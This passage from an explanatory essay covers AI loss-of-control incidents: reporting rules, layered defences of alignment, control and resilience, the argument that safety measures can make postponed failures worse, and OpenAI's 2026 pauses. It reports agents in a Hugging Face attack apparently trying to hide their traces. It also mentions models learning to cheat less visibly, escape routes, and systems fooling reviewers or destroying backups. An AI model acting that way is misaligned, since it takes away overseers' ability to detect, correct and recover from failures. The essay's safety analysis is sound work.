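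Existing reporting rules can overlook near misses, which may reveal the same faults as disasters. A California law in force since January 2026 requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, although the law also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The European Union requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, which its law defines by the harm they cause.

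There are also public collections such as the AI Incident Database. Kapoor and Narayanan consider it valuable, but it draws on news reports, so it leaves out incidents that journalists don't hear about or don't find interesting. They want governments to require reports of adverse events and to protect whistleblowers. A reporting duty would take up developers' time and embarrass them, and a detailed report could show attackers where a system is weak. Confidential reports to an independent body, as in aviation, would reduce that risk.

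Reporting also depends on someone noticing the accident. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), which deliberately leaves out hedges, asserts that detection matters more than prevention. That is plausible when an agent misuses a computer account, because somebody can close the account, but it is wrong for a released pathogen, because detection may come too late to prevent most of the harm.

### Several layers of defence

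In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue that alignment alone can't prevent accidents like the Hugging Face attack. They put more weight on control, which means limiting what an agent can do even if it isn't aligned. In their view, known control methods would have prevented that attack, though more capable agents will require better ones. They expect extra spending to do more good on control than on alignment, and they want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do.

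The Hungarian news site Origo describes an approach with four layers. Developers align the system, restrict what it can do, and protect the networks it might attack, while everyone prepares to recover if all three fail.

The later layers are part of what Kapoor and Narayanan call resilience, which they define, following the legal scholars Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens, as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm". In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they contrast resilience with keeping powerful AI in a few hands. That strategy relies on a single barrier, which could be broken by one discovery that made models much cheaper to train. The damage would be greater if people had neglected every other defence.

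Kapoor and Narayanan's example of resilience is the response to computer worms, which spread through the early internet and caused billions of dollars in damage. Software companies paid people to report flaws, tested their programs automatically and got better at distributing fixes, and governments didn't restrict access to computers. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that this transition was painful, and they expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk from AI attacks.

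Governments can fail to fund resilience even when it is cheap. A 2019 report for the World Health Organization and the World Bank estimated that adequate pandemic preparation would cost one or two dollars per person per year in most countries. Governments mostly didn't pay, even though at least 11 high-level panels made recommendations after the 2009 flu pandemic. Kapoor and Narayanan think voters reward politicians more for relief after a disaster than for preparing before it. Insurance doesn't make up for this lack of preparation, because insurers can't absorb the largest losses, and Lloyd's won't cover severe state-backed cyberattacks.

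The main objection is that a superintelligent system might get through every layer of protection. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that control is enough without alignment. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) identifies seven general conditions, each of which might defeat many safety techniques. For example, many techniques rely on people or AI systems to judge an AI's work. If judging the work is not much easier than doing it, they could all fail together.

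Designers should include some layers of protection that don't depend on judging an AI's work. An offline backup, for example, still works if every reviewer was fooled. But a system trying to prevent recovery could destroy the backups first, as ransomware gangs already try to do, so some of them should be kept out of its reach.

Kapoor and Narayanan now say they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they paid too little attention to accidents during development and testing.

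### When postponing a failure makes it worse

Some safety measures might do harm by working for a while. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, imagine a climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk for her hands. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't stop her from falling eventually. Giving it to her could therefore turn a few broken bones into a death. The argument about AI has four premises:

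1. A safety failure is certain to happen. (For AI, this means an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect the result to be.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power at which people should expect the first failure.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

People therefore shouldn't adopt the safety measures. For example, if the damage a system can do doubles every year, postponing an inevitable failure by two years makes it four times as bad. Cappelen and colleagues don't extend this argument to aircraft maintenance checklists, which don't obviously make later accidents more dangerous.

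One reply is that failure may not be certain, because a system has some chance of never failing if its hazard falls fast enough, as the earlier lifetime arithmetic showed. Suppose that an AI system without safety measures is certain to have an accident that kills 10,000 people, and that with them it has a 5% chance of an accident that kills 100,000. The measures reduce the expected number of deaths from 10,000 to 5,000, although the worst case kills ten times as many people.

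Cappelen and colleagues answer that if the possible damage grows without limit, safety must become almost perfect to keep up. They doubt it can, because safety depends on fallible people and equipment, and preventing harm takes more precision than causing it. Even if AI became equally good at both, they expect that prevention would sooner or later fall behind by chance.

These are reasons to expect failure, but they don't prove it is certain. Preventing harm also doesn't always require precision. A lift's emergency brake, for example, only has to grip. The damage may also have a limit. According to a footnote in the paper, a climber's fall can't get any worse above a certain height. Similarly, if a system could already kill everyone, delaying its failure would give people more years to live without making the outcome worse, unless some fates are worse than extinction, which is possible according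 to the paper.

*AI Survival Stories*, a later paper by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne that shares two authors with the earlier one, examines more closely four ways humanity might avoid being destroyed by AI. Technical obstacles could keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, or people could ban the research that would make it so. If AI does become that powerful, its goals might keep it from destroying humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable any system that would.

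Another reply concerns the third premise. In a LessWrong forum discussion of *AI Safety*, a reader objected that the paper overlooks the main safety measure its opponents want, which is to stop development. Halting or reversing development would avoid the greater damage that more powerful systems could do when they fail.

Delay can also give people time to learn. Cappelen and colleagues consider a version of this reply, that a worse first failure would teach people more, and answer that each new attempt would then face the same problem as the first. Christiano's answer to Yudkowsky, that people can learn from earlier failures, works better here because the paper counts only events that kill at least 10,000 people, so many smaller accidents could come first.

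This works only if safety measures leave the small accidents visible. Anthropic's workaround of December 2024 hid a bug for months, and penalties for cheating sometimes teach a model to cheat less visibly. Like the climber's chalk, such measures remove the warning and leave the cause. Cappelen and colleagues accept that handles fixed to the rock could be a good idea, since the climber can also grab them to slow her fall. Their argument applies most strongly to measures that postpone a failure without also limiting its damage.

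### When learning from accidents stops

People can't learn from an accident they don't notice. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* on loss of control describes the most dangerous case as one so gradual that nobody notices until it is too late. The institute's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes five warning levels for tracking signs of loss of control. At level 0 nobody has seen any signs, at level 1 they appear only in research or controlled tests, and at level 2 they include isolated incidents in real use. The Hugging Face attack is hard to place on this scale because it began in a test but hit a real company.

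Kapoor and Narayanan find that attack partly reassuring, since the agents were bad at hiding their traces and people found out while such agents were still far from causing serious harm. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* describes the agents as acting in ways that seemed designed to avoid detection. The agents may have tried to hide and done it badly, which suggests that designers shouldn't count on later systems being as easy to catch.

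Learning from an accident also fails if the next one happens before the repair is finished. In October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia and killed 189 people. Within two weeks, Boeing and the FAA had warned pilots that a faulty sensor could push the aircraft's nose down. The aircraft kept flying while Boeing worked on new software, and less than five months after the first crash, another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia and killed 157. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft only after the second crash.

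OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were a way to avoid that mistake. The two-week pause in August and the 11-day stop in September show that a leading developer can stop for a while when it sees a problem, and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that it can hold back a finished model. A pause that covers both training and use stops the climb, so the argument about chalk doesn't apply to it.

But OpenAI chose these pauses itself, and the incident behind the September pause shows that its repairs after the Hugging Face attack had left at least one way out. If rivals keep working during a pause, the world's most powerful AI may also keep getting more powerful. Altman said companies should slow down if safety can't stay ahead, whether or not their rivals do. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, replied that they should "go ahead" and not pretend they needed permission.

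Christiano wants to slow development now partly so that later pauses will work, according to the introduction to his lectures in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026). Slowing down now would delay the benefits of AI, perhaps including better safety research, but it would provide a tested way to slow development later.

OpenAI paused after accidents that people could still repair. If a system could cause irreversible harm, its developers would have to stop on weaker evidence, such as a failed escape attempt or a fault in a less capable model.
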